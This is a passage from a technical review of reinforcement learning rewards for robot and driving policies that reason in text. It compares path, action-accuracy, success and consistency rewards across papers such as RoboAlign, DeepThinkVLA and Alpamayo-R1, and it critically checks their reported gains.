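$$C_k = s_k\sum_{n=0}^{H-1} x_n\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2H}\right), \qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/H},\quad s_k=\sqrt{2/H}\ \text{ for } k>0$$

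The coefficient *C*₀ is proportional to the average command. *C*₁ captures a slow rise or fall over the chunk, and later coefficients capture faster changes. Robot motion is mostly smooth, so the later coefficients tend to be small. FAST multiplies every coefficient by a constant, typically 10, and rounds the results to whole numbers, which turns many into zeros.

For example, the one-dimensional commands 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have discrete cosine transform coefficients of 1.00, −0.45, 0 and −0.03. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 10, −4, 0 and 0. Reversing these steps gives 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, so the two nonzero integers preserve most of the motion.

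Next, FAST lists the *C*₀ coefficient of every dimension, then every *C*₁, and so on. Byte-pair encoding, a method for building language models' vocabularies, then replaces frequent runs of numbers with single tokens. On BridgeV2, a dataset of tabletop tasks, this reduces a second of motion from 35 tokens to an average of 20, and for the two-armed robot from 700 to 53. The sequences that Kim and colleagues print are only five or six tokens long.

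Because of this order, the early tokens describe the overall shape of the motion and later ones add detail. Pertsch and colleagues found that robots behave more steadily when the model predicts this shape first.

The compression also makes the sequence fragile. One token can stand for two coefficients and another for ten, so a wrong token may shift all the coefficients after it. The sequence may also contain the wrong number of coefficients, and *OAT* (2026) points out that such a sequence doesn't correspond to any valid chunk. *ReAT* (2026) tests a FAST policy on 300 moments from bucket-stacking demonstrations. All 300 demonstrated sequences decoded correctly. The policy's own sequences had the wrong number of coefficients 84% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 88% of the time when it sampled.

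### The prefix reward

RoboAlign's accuracy score is the share of the target sequence that the model matches before its first error. If the target has *m* tokens,

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{m}\max\{\,i : \text{the first } i \text{ generated tokens equal the first } i \text{ target tokens}\,\}$$

with a score of zero if the first token is wrong. The total reward averages this with a format score of 0 or 1:

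$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{acc}})$$

Suppose the target has seven tokens. A well-formatted response that gets the first three tokens right and the fourth wrong scores 3/7 for accuracy, for a total reward of 0.71. A well-formatted response that gets only the second token wrong scores 1/7 for accuracy and 0.57 in total.

GRPO compares responses in groups of five, so the effect of this strictness depends on the rest of the group:

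| Correct tokens, out of seven | Matched before first error | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 3 | 0.71 | +1.83 |
| All except the second | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| All except the first | 0 | 0.50 | −0.91 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | −0.91 |

A response with six correct tokens gets no reinforcement, while one with three is strongly reinforced. If all five responses follow the format but miss the first token, they all earn 0.5 and the group contributes nothing to training. Kim and colleagues give an example close to the fourth row, about moving an orange cloth. Before reinforcement learning, the model got the last three of five tokens right but the first two wrong, and its accuracy score was zero.

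FAST partly justifies this, because after an error, a token that matches the target may no longer describe the same part of the motion. The reward also concentrates on the overall shape of the movement until the model gets that right. That shape is roughly what a phrase like "move down toward the cup" can express, so written reasoning is most likely to help there.

The reward is much harder to justify for near misses. Token numbers are only labels, so the score doesn't distinguish a close token from a distant one. Coefficients are rounded, so 4.4 becomes 4 and 4.6 becomes 5, and two almost identical motions can have different first tokens. Relying on a single demonstration is also a weakness here, as it was for plans, but the comparison is stricter, and an equally good grasp from another side will usually score zero.

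Describing motion in ordinary words allows a more forgiving score, because an error of one centimetre can be penalised less than an error of ten. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate descriptions such as "move forward 3 cm" and "close gripper". A program can read the numbers and compare them with the demonstrated motion, which gives GRPO a reward without a separate judge. The descriptions don't control the robot directly, since the action expert can't use them as input and the finished policy doesn't generate them.

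### Why the cold start includes reasoning

For RoboAlign's cold start, Kim and colleagues used 1.88 million questions and answers about images and robot scenes, plus 400,000 motor sequences from BridgeV2. About 76,000 of the questions came with reasoning written by another model trained with GRPO. The researchers kept only the reasoning samples with correct answers.

All of this reasoning leads to answers to multiple-choice questions, and the motor sequences come without reasoning. The model first combines the two during reinforcement learning, when it is prompted to reason and then output an action.

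The transfer works surprisingly well. When told to pick up a cup, the model wrote that the gripper was open and above the cup, so it should move down next. A model trained without the reasoning data wrote only "Go to the cup." Such short answers would be a problem for GRPO, which can select better reasoning only if the sampled texts differ. If all five responses contain the same short sentence, any difference in reward comes from random variation in the action tokens, so training could still improve the actions but would have no better reasoning to reinforce. Kim and colleagues support this argument with one pair of responses and do not report reinforcement learning without the reasoning data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

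*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason and then write a short instruction, such as "push the blue cube to the green star", for a separate, frozen controller. A judge model rewards it when the instruction means the same as an expert's and the reasoning explains the choice. In early experiments, open models small enough for real-time control produced shallow reasoning that did not keep track of progress or failed attempts, so the researchers trained on an expert model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. They skipped this step on a grocery-packing task, and reinforcement learning still outperformed imitation without reasoning. How much written reasoning a model needs to train on before reinforcement learning probably depends on the task and the original model.

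### What reinforcement learning added

The reinforcement stage used 12,800 motor sequences from BridgeV2, less than 1% as many examples as the cold start. It took about an hour on eight GPUs, compared with 30 hours for the cold start. Kim and colleagues then froze the model and trained a new action head for each benchmark.

| Training of the backbone | LIBERO success (%) | CALVIN, tasks completed in a row (of 5) | Real robot success (%) |
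|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-VL) | 73.9 | 2.16 | 32.3 |
| Questions and answers only | 79.6 | 2.32 | not reported |
| Motor tokens only | 81.5 | 1.26 | not reported |
| Full cold start | 78.7 | 1.89 | 55.2 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | 86.8 | 2.57 | 66.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved on the cold-start model by 8.1 points (about 10%) on LIBERO, 0.68 tasks (about 36%) on CALVIN and 11.5 points (about 21%) on the real robot. The abstract gives relative gains of 17.5%, 18.9% and 106.6% over supervised baselines, but those figures match a comparison with the original Qwen model.

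Almost all of the LIBERO gain comes from the Goal category, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. Success there rose from 59.0% to 87.2%. It rose from 65.6% to 70.0% on longer tasks and barely changed in the other two categories. The original Qwen2.5-VL had an unusually low Goal score of 42.4%, so it had much room to improve in that category. The newer Qwen3-VL already scored 90.0% on Goal without extra training, and reinforcement learning raised its LIBERO average only from 89.5% to about 92%, mostly through gains on longer tasks.

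On the real robot, the success rate improved on two of the four tasks and did not change on the other two. The description of the trials is ambiguous, but every success rate matches a whole number of successes out of 24, which suggests 24 trials per task. In that case, the improvement is 11 more successes in 96 attempts, and chance could explain part of it.

Besides the reward, the two stages differ in which parameters were trained. Kim and colleagues froze the vision encoder during the cold start but trained all parameters during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues gained 18 points by letting the encoder learn from motor tokens before they froze it, and RoboAlign's action head also works with a frozen backbone. Some of RoboAlign's gain may therefore come from updating the encoder. Supervised training on the same 12,800 examples, with the encoder unfrozen, would help separate this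 effect from that of the reward.

### Words, image paths or motor commands

Kim and colleagues also compared three reinforcement learning targets on the same cold-started model. One version had to choose the right direction of movement, such as "move left", from several options. Another planned a path in the image and received ThinkAct's path reward. The third was RoboAlign itself.

| Target of the reward | LIBERO Goal (%) | LIBERO Long (%) | Average of all four categories (%) |
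|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| Direction in words | 90.0 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| Path in the image | 87.8 | 64.6 | 85.1 |
| Motor commands | 87.2 | 70.0 | 86.8 |

All three rewards improved results in the Goal category, so the gain there doesn't depend on scoring motor commands. Even rewarding the choice of a direction in words produced 4.9 of the 8.1 points. On longer tasks, only scoring motor commands improved on the cold start.

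The average lead over image paths is 1.7 points. With 2,000 trials per model, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.1 points, and retraining the models could change the result further. The path version also had only 6,000 examples, fewer than half as many as RoboAlign. The comparison somewhat supports motor commands as a target, especially for long tasks, but it doesn't show that a path reward with equal data would do worse.

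### A better backbone without written reasoning

Kim and colleagues examined the model's internal representations to find out what reinforcement learning had changed. They used 20 demonstrations of one long LIBERO task, putting two mugs on two plates. They divided the time steps into 32 classes by aligning the recorded robot states with dynamic time warping, so each class roughly corresponds to a stage of the task. They then gave the model only the image and the instruction.

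A nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the class of each time step as the most common class among the five time steps with the most similar internal representations. If the model represents "about to grasp the second mug" differently from "just released the first", the neighbours will mostly come from the right stage and the prediction will be correct.

For the original model, 39.1% of the guesses were correct. The cold start raised this to 43.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.8%. Accuracy improved even though the training images came from a different robot dataset. An action head can respond differently to two situations only if its input distinguishes them, so sharper representations could plausibly explain better control.

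However, this test used Qwen3-VL, while the main results used Qwen2.5-VL. On Qwen3-VL, the 27-point gain in classification came with a gain of only about three points in LIBERO success. The test also covered only one task, which is limited evidence for a claim about representations in general.

The finished policy appears to generate no reasoning when it runs, although the paper's title mentions test-time reasoning. The new action head takes the internal states of the backbone's 18th layer as input, and Kim and colleagues describe no step in which the deployed policy generates text. The nearest-neighbour test likewise measures the model's response to an image and an instruction, without any reasoning in between.

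The reasoning can therefore help only through training, and even then may contribute little. Training the action tokens alone with the reward could improve the representations, and Kim and colleagues do not test a version that generates motor commands without reasoning first. In their example, the written reasoning did become more specific. Before reinforcement learning, it described approaching, grasping and moving the cloth. Afterwards, it also mentioned that the gripper already seemed to be aligned with the cloth. The model's score on a benchmark of robot reasoning also rose, from 1.14 to 1.38 out of 3. But the backbone might have improved just as much without the more specific text.

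Reasoning at run time has a clear role in *R³*, because the controller depends on the instruction that follows the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning at run time led to better generalisation than using it only as a training signal. The difference from RoboAlign may come from the tasks as well as the design, since the tasks in *R³* require the model to keep track of unfinished arrangements and recover from failed moves.

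### When supervised reasoning helps

Supervised reasoning made the policy worse in a test by Kim and colleagues, who present reinforcement learning as an alternative. They used the format and data of Zawalski and colleagues, whose policy had outperformed RT-2-X, a model seven times its size. Papers on two supervised methods from later in 2026 also report large gains.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) introduces ERVLA, a policy trained on almost a million robot trajectories with automatically generated reasoning. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, add reasoning to existing policies, including π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. The three tests differ in much more than the wording of the text:

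| Supervised method | Reasoning examples | Parts trained for control | Text at run time | Success without and with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison in RoboAlign | 12,800 | New action head only | None | 78.7 and 67.7 (LIBERO) |
| ERVLA | 226 million | Whole model | None | 70.8 and 86.9 (LIBERO-Plus) |
| ARC with π0.5 | 1.2 million | Whole model | Written by a separate model | 28.0 and 45.3 (RoboLab-120) |

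LIBERO-Plus changes the cameras, lighting, layout and wording of the original LIBERO tasks. On VLABench, which tests unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions, training with reasoning raised ERVLA's success rate from 40.9% to 53.2%. In both comparisons, the version without reasoning learned actions in the same way.

ERVLA also tested which parts of the reasoning text help. The model generated its reasoning and then FAST tokens, much as RoboAlign does during training. Without reasoning, it succeeded in 19.0% of VLABench trials. Stating only the goal lowered the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. Describing the gripper's movement raised it by 4.1 points, listing a path of image points raised it by 4.8, and combining all the fields raised it by 8.2. Plans and explanations were useful mainly alongside a concrete description of motion. Zha and colleagues similarly found that explaining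 the next movement through contact and geometry worked better than a combination of subtasks, object boxes and image paths.

Errors in the labels may explain much of the conflict with RoboAlign. ERVLA labelled the benchmark tasks by replaying them in a simulator, which gives nearly exact coordinates. In real datasets such as Bridge, the coordinates come from detectors and can jump between almost identical frames. With pretraining on Bridge, gripper coordinates lowered VLABench success by 5.6 points and object boxes lowered it by 6.1. Randomly omitting the reasoning from some training examples reduced these drops to 0.8 and 1.0 points. RoboAlign's supervised comparison used Bridge data with similar fields and was tested on LIBERO, so the same kind of noise may have affected it.

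Adding data did not solve the problem when the text came directly before the action tokens. When the researchers added three more datasets to Bridge, success on familiar VLABench tasks fell to 3.6 points below a model with no pretraining, even though they sometimes omitted the reasoning. They attribute this to errors in the text that carry over into the actions. ERVLA avoids this by generating the motion separately and leaving out the text at run time. It also trains the backbone to predict actions through an extra output branch. Removing that branch reduced LIBERO-Plus success to 61.9%, a larger drop than removing the reasoning caused. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that a backbone needs a training signal from motor commands, although here the signal comes from supervised learning.

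ARC uses text at run time. Each passage describes the current state and why it matters, what is likely to follow, the intended effect, the next action, what to avoid, and progress toward completion. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5 on reasoning in the style of Zawalski and colleagues, its action expert directed most of its attention to the image and very little to the text. They suggest that the text adds little because the model can predict much of it from the image and instruction. With their own format, attention to the text increased substantially. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that the text influences the actions, because a network can attend to an input without its output changing much.

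Even with the new format, π0.5 generated almost the same actions when they gave it text that contradicted the situation. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training texts with contradictory ones and penalised the model for staying close to the demonstrated action **a** in those cases:

$$L_{\text{contradiction}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ m - \mathrm{MAE}(\hat{\mathbf a}, \mathbf a)\right)^2\right]$$

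MAE is the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated commands, and *m* is a margin. If the margin were 0.3, a prediction 0.1 away from the demonstration would incur a penalty of 0.04, and one more than 0.3 away would incur none. The penalty gives the model a direct incentive to use the text, which the supervised comparison in RoboAlign lacks. But it doesn't specify what the contradictory text should make the robot do, so a model could avoid the penalty by moving in any way that differs enough from the demonstration.

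According to the *ARC* project page, success on real-robot tasks that require reasoning rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. But during these tests, a separate vision-language model with 35 billion parameters writes the text, because the policies' own language components were less reliable at this. The original π0.5 works without that help. With vague instructions, success on RoboLab-120 rose from 15.2% to 45.1%, and much of this gain could come from the larger model interpreting them. Tests with different parts of the text suggest that the explanation helps beyond the command for the next action alone. ARC therefore shows that a policy can benefit from reasoning supplied by a stronger model, whereas RoboAlign improves the backbone itself.

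## Scoring success in the executed task

A success reward depends only on what the robot achieves. The policy runs a whole episode in a simulator or on a robot, and the episode earns 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. A good grasp from an unusual side earns 1, although it would usually earn 0 if the target were one demonstration's motor tokens. However, the robot has to carry out every attempt, and each attempt provides only one bit of information.

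### One round of training

*Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) clearly describes the procedure for policies that write no reasoning. Each round begins with a start state (an instruction and an initial scene), typically taken from a demonstration. The policy attempts the task until it succeeds or runs out of time. The simulator then resets to the same start state for another attempt, for a total of *K* attempts. Sharing a start state makes the comparison fair, since otherwise an attempt could succeed because its scene was easier rather than because the policy acted better.

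The advantage of attempt *k* is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)\big)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. As in *DAPO*, training discards groups without mixed results. Once the batch is full, training updates the policy and starts a new round.

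Discarded groups make rollouts (complete attempts at the task) expensive. If the policy succeeds from a start state with probability *p*, all *K* attempts have the same result with probability *p*ᴷ + (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For groups of 16, the size that *In-Context VLA* uses, this gives:

| Chance of success | Groups with no signal | Rollouts per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no usable groups |
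| 4% | 52% | 33 |
| 50% | almost none | 16 |
| 97% | 61% | 41 |
| 99% | 85% | 108 |

Tan and colleagues therefore start from a supervised policy that succeeds at least occasionally. With one demonstration, such a policy's success rate rose from below 4% to over 97% within 15 rounds. The signal also fades as the success rate nears 100%, a problem that *PolicyTrim* (2026) raises too.

Each rollout is also slow because a robot policy needs a new image after every action chunk, whereas a language model can write an answer without interruption. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up rollouts by running and rendering many simulated scenes in parallel.

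Training on a physical robot also requires resetting the objects after each attempt. *EXPO-FT* (2026) covers eight real tasks, with automatic resets for some and manual ones for others. Its rule-based detectors recognise success with over 95% accuracy. That is adequate early in training, but errors matter more later. If a policy succeeds 97% of the time and the detector mislabels 5% of attempts, false failures outnumber real ones.

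*World-Env* (2025) uses a learned world model instead of a robot or conventional simulator. The world model predicts what the camera would see, and a vision-language model scores the resulting video between 0 and 1, so the reward depends on the accuracy of both models.

### How DeepThinkVLA generates text and motion

DeepThinkVLA applies a success reward to a policy that reasons. Yin and colleagues built the policy from π0-FAST, which generates FAST tokens, and cold-started it on 273,465 annotated frames from LIBERO. A large cloud-based model annotated the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model trained on those annotations labelled the frames in between. The annotation prompt set a limit of 50 words for reasoning about the current scene, to be followed by the next subgoal. The trained policy writes similar short passages.

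After each passage, the policy fills in a block of blank slots, one for each number in the action chunk. A LIBERO chunk has 10 commands with seven dimensions each, so it needs 70 slots. Each slot takes one of 2,048 values. Every slot has a fixed meaning, so a wrong value doesn't shift the ones after it the way an error in a FAST sequence can.

The text and the action slots use different attention patterns, which determine what each position can draw on. A word can draw on the image, the instruction and earlier words, but not on later words, which don't exist yet. An action slot can draw on the image, the instruction, the whole text and every other slot. Yin and colleagues argue that this suits motion, because the parts of a command, such as movement and rotation, often have to be decided together.

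The slots are blank during supervised training as well. If they contained the demonstrated commands, the model could read off the answers instead of predicting them. A single pass through the network then gives probabilities for the whole chunk:

$$\pi(a \mid o, z) = \prod_{h=1}^{10}\prod_{d=1}^{7}\pi(a_{h,d}\mid o, z)$$

Here *h* is the command's position in the chunk and *d* is the dimension. The slots exchange information while the network computes the probabilities, but the policy then chooses each number separately.

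Filling the slots in parallel saves time, which matters when training needs thousands of rollouts. The researchers also trained π0-FAST to generate the same kind of reasoning and its actions in one token-by-token stream. This version took four times as long as the original, and its LIBERO success rate fell from 85.5% to 81.3%. DeepThinkVLA took 1.4 times as long and reached 96.8% before any reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues attribute the whole 15.5-point difference to the way the model generates actions. But DeepThinkVLA also replaced FAST's compressed tokens, so the two models differ in more than their attention pattern.

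### Results before and after reinforcement learning

The reinforcement stage uses GRPO, with a reward for success and a small one for correct formatting. Neither reward depends on what the text says.

| DeepThinkVLA test | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO, policy trained without text | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| LIBERO with restricted joints | 64.8 | 72.6 |
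| LIBERO with restricted joints, text masked | 60.5 | 68.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

On standard LIBERO, the improvement is about four episodes in 2,000, which could easily be due to chance. LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions, shows no effect. The gains appear when movement itself is harder, as in the restricted-joint test, where the arm has to reach familiar goals with unfamiliar motions, and in RoboTwin, where two-armed tasks involve more difficult contact with objects. RoboTwin's medium-length tasks gained 9.5 points, but its longest gained only 3.5.

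The abstract reports a lead of 21.7 points over the strongest baseline on RoboTwin, but that is the lead over π0-FAST. The older π0 scores higher, averaging about 49% in the same results, so the lead over the best competitor listed is roughly 10 points.

Yin and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on a physical robot, because it would have required many unsafe attempts. Their supervised policy succeeded in 45% of 60 real trials.

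### The claim of a causal link

Yin and colleagues claim that the success reward causally links the text to the action. Their main evidence is a test that restricts the robot's joints. The supervised policy lost 32.0 points in this test, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by π0-FAST, which writes no reasoning. They infer from this that supervised reasoning merely imitates the style of the annotations. After reinforcement learning, the policy lost only 24.4 points, and this rose to 27.7 when they replaced the text with placeholders. They conclude that reinforcement learning turned the text into a working plan.

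The masking results from before reinforcement learning don't support this conclusion. With restricted joints, masking the text lowered the success rate by 4.3 points for the supervised policy and by 3.8 points after reinforcement learning with the success reward. By this measure, the text mattered about equally in both cases. Reinforcement learning improved the policy by 7.8 points with its text and by 8.3 without it, so the extra robustness doesn't seem to come from reading the text.

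After reinforcement learning, the policy trained without any text scored 93.8% on LIBERO, 3.2 points below the full policy. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. That seems right, but the difference was already 4.1 points before reinforcement learning. Masking the finished policy's text on standard LIBERO lowers its score by only half a point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to write the text, which fits the idea that reasoning improves a model's internal representations during training.

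The text can still affect the motion. Replacing it with random content reduced LIBERO success to 85.1%, and success in the Goal category to 60.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses coherent text when it is present and falls back on the image when it is missing. Random text may instead disrupt the policy simply because it looks unlike anything in training. The comparison also seems to mix versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show which stage made the policy sensitive to text. Karnik, Lee and colleagues later corrected false statements in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and found task success largely unchanged (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026).

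### One bit for a whole episode

RoboTwin's longest tasks run for up to 650 steps. With 10 steps per chunk and 14 numbers per command, one episode can contain 65 passages of text and 9,100 motor values, all of which receive the same advantage. If the robot sorts every bottle correctly except the last, which it drops, training makes the 64 good passages less likely along with the one that preceded the mistake.

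Credit assignment means working out which parts of an episode deserve the reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) divides this problem for language-model agents into finding which turn mattered and then which tokens within that turn mattered, and a robot policy that reasons faces both parts.

Averaging over many episodes helps, because a useful passage will precede success more often than a useless one. But if a passage raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it would take about 5,000 episodes with the passage and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A passage that doesn't affect the action doesn't change the chance of success.

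The balance between text and action also matters. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) studies language-model agents whose output is less than 16% action tokens, and its method shifts weight from the reasoning toward the actions. The imbalance is milder in DeepThinkVLA, where about 50 words of text precede 70 motor values.

*TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question of which step mattered. Its policy, OpenVLA, writes no reasoning, so the method assigns credit only among motor commands. The method also needs more than a single success-or-failure reward per episode. For each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote a reward function that scores every step by the stage the robot has reached, such as approaching the object.

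Let *r*ᵢ,ₜ be the score of attempt *i* at step *t*, and *R*ᵢ its total over the episode. The method calculates one advantage for the step and another for the episode, then adds them with weights α₁ and α₂:

$$A_{i,t} = \alpha_1\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}_j(r_{j,t})}{\mathrm{std}_j(r_{j,t})} + \alpha_2\,\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}_j(R_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j(R_j)}$$

Suppose three robots attempt the same task. At step 50, robot A is still approaching the object while B and C have grasped it, but B drops it later. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the advantages at step 50 might be:

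| Robot | Score at step 50 | Step advantage | Episode total | Episode advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.15 | 300 | 0 | −0.35 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 250 | −1 | −0.53 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 350 | +1 | +0.87 |

The step advantage softens the penalty for B's good grasp, which would be −0.70 from the episode alone. It doesn't remove the penalty.

On ten LIBERO tasks, the supervised policy averaged 86.4% success. Training with the step advantage alone reduced this to 73.6%, the episode advantage alone gave 86.8%, and the two combined gave 91.0%. The combination looks useful, but Chen and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each task and reported the best of several training runs. Both choices favour the full method and, with 50 trials per task, could account for much of its 4.6-point gain over the supervised policy.

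Another solution is a learned value function. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) keeps a single success label per episode and trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until success. If the prediction drops sharply after an action, the action probably helped. Tan and colleagues rejected this approach because they expected the second network to need roughly the capacity of the policy itself. The second network in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* has 670 million parameters. Neither approach evaluates a passage of reasoning separately from the motor commands that follow it.

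### Training only the actions

*In-Context VLA* avoids the problem of assigning credit to reasoning because its policy, VLA-Talker, uses evidence from perception tools instead of writing a rationale. One tool detects the objects named in the instruction, another estimates depth, and a vision-language model serves as a fallback when the detector has low confidence. A program turns the results into a short description, such as "the mug is 42 pixels to the right of the gripper and 44 below it". The policy receives this text at the start, whenever the gripper opens or closes, and at regular checks.

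Supervised training covers only the action tokens, with the description as context. GRPO then rewards task success, again updating on action tokens only. A lucky success can't make a false description more probable, because the policy never generates descriptions. The paper reports that tool calls fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 per episode during GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with an update based on action tokens alone.

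On LIBERO, the original policy scored 90.4%. Supervised training with the evidence raised this to 95.6%, and the success reward then raised it to 97.4%. Applying the reward directly to the original policy lowered its score to 87.8%, so the cold start mattered here too.

Success also depended on the source of the text, falling to 84.3% when the model's own guesses replaced the tool results. A detector and a depth estimator can add information that the policy failed to extract from the image, which would explain the drop.

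The case against written reasoning is weaker. *In-Context VLA* compares VLA-Talker with a version that generates the same evidence as text before acting. It reports that version's LIBERO score as 96.2%, 87.6% and 81.5% in three different comparisons, so avoiding written reasoning improves the score by anywhere from about one point to about sixteen. The difference in speed is clearer, with VLA-Talker making 12.8 decisions per second compared with 2.8 for the text version.

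### New solutions and saturated benchmarks

The best argument for success rewards is that they let the robot find its own solution. Li and colleagues describe a policy that learned to push an object into place, a behaviour they call "pushcut", although its demonstrations showed only grasping. A path reward or an action-accuracy reward would have penalised pushing. Reinforcement learning with a success reward also raised their policy's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks from about 17% to 91.7%, after supervised training on only one demonstration per task.

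Success rewards can also reinforce recovery from mistakes, because an episode in which the robot drops an object, picks it up and finishes earns the same reward as a flawless one. In an example from Yin and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA drops some butter, writes that the butter needs to go into the basket, and picks it up again, while π0-FAST keeps repeating a failed grasp. However, π0-FAST is a different policy, not DeepThinkVLA before reinforcement learning, so the success reward may not be the cause of the difference.

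The same freedom means that the reward ignores some differences between successful attempts. *PolicyTrim* notes that slow and quick successes earn the same reward, and adds a bonus for using fewer steps. A policy could also knock over a cup on the way to its goal and earn a reward of 1, unless the definition of success excludes this.

Near-perfect scores make it hard to tell what reasoning contributes. On LIBERO, DeepThinkVLA writes its own reasoning and scores 97.0%, VLA-Talker reads descriptions from tools and scores 97.4%, and the policy trained by Li and colleagues uses no reasoning text and scores 99.1%. On the twelve RoboTwin tasks that Yin and colleagues used, the policy from Li and colleagues improved from 38.3% to 68.8%, compared with 59.3% for DeepThinkVLA. The base models and training data differ, so these results don't show that reasoning hurts performance, but they do show that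 a policy can benefit from a success reward without writing any reasoning.

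## Scoring agreement between stated and generated motion

A consistency reward depends on what the policy wrote before it moved, unlike path, action-accuracy and success rewards. To compute it, engineers have to extract a statement about motion from the text, measure the generated motion in the same terms, and decide how closely the two must match. Driving suits this approach because a short list of phrases such as "slow down" and "turn left" covers most of what a car does, and a program can check each one against a planned trajectory.

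### Three rewards in one driving policy

*Alpamayo-R1* combines a consistency reward with a score for the quality of the reasoning and a score for the trajectory.

A large reasoning model acts as the critic that gives the reasoning score. It receives the latest camera images, the annotated reasoning for the scene and the policy's own reasoning, then grades the policy's reasoning from 0 to 5. The grade is 5 if the behaviour and its causes fully match the annotation, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the explanation is incomplete or slightly wrong, 1 if the text describes the wrong behaviour, and 0 if it is unrelated or opposite to the annotation. NVIDIA's researchers chose this method because they expect large reasoning models to be better at judging an explanation of driving than at writing one. The grade measures how closely the policy's reasoning matches the annotation, which explains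 what the human driver did.

For the consistency reward, a program converts the policy's trajectory into meta-actions, which are simple labels for the car's motion from moment to moment. There are seven labels for speed, including gentle and strong braking, and seven for direction, including gentle and sharp steering to either side. The program then parses the reasoning text for the intended behaviour, and a set of rules compares the two:

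$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if text and trajectory match in both speed and direction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the stated plan is for the car to slow down and keep its lane, a trajectory that slows down but drifts into the next lane scores 0. Text also scores 0 if the parser can't find a recognised driving decision in it.

The trajectory score has three terms:

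$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_{\text{L2}}\,\|x_{\text{pred}}-x_{\text{expert}}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_{\text{jerk}}\,J(x_{\text{pred}})$$

The first term is the squared distance from the human driver's trajectory. The second applies if the planned trajectory hits an obstacle, and the third measures jerk, or abrupt changes in acceleration. All three terms grow as the driving gets worse, so the weights λ must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

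The update also differs from the standard GRPO formula. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, training maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid o), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta A_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta A_j)}, \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Here β controls how strongly training favours the better responses, whereas in the standard formula it was the weight of the drift penalty. All the weights *w*ᵢ are positive, so training teaches the model to imitate every response in the group, but the good ones more strongly. With β = 1, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Subtracting the mean reward r̄ doesn't change the weights, because it cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

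Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained on selected scenes. They favoured scenes where the model's probabilities matched the rewards least, for example where it gave the highest probability to a response with a low reward. They also added a similar number of random scenes.

A response consists of the reasoning text and 128 trajectory tokens, two for each of the 64 waypoints. The backbone generates both, so the rewards can change either. But when the car drives, the action expert generates the trajectory. The consistency reward therefore appears to score a trajectory that the car doesn't follow, and it can improve the expert's trajectory only by changing the internal states the backbone passes to the expert.

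### What the consistency term changed

The researchers compared several combinations of rewards on a model with half a billion parameters. A close encounter means that the car passes too near another road user.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
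| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

Rewarding reasoning alone raised the reasoning grade by almost half, but average displacement error got slightly worse and consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53. In one example, the supervised model described a construction site as ordinary driving, while the trained model wrote that the car should move right to avoid the barriers. If the trajectory still goes straight in such a case, improving the text has introduced a contradiction between the text and the motion.

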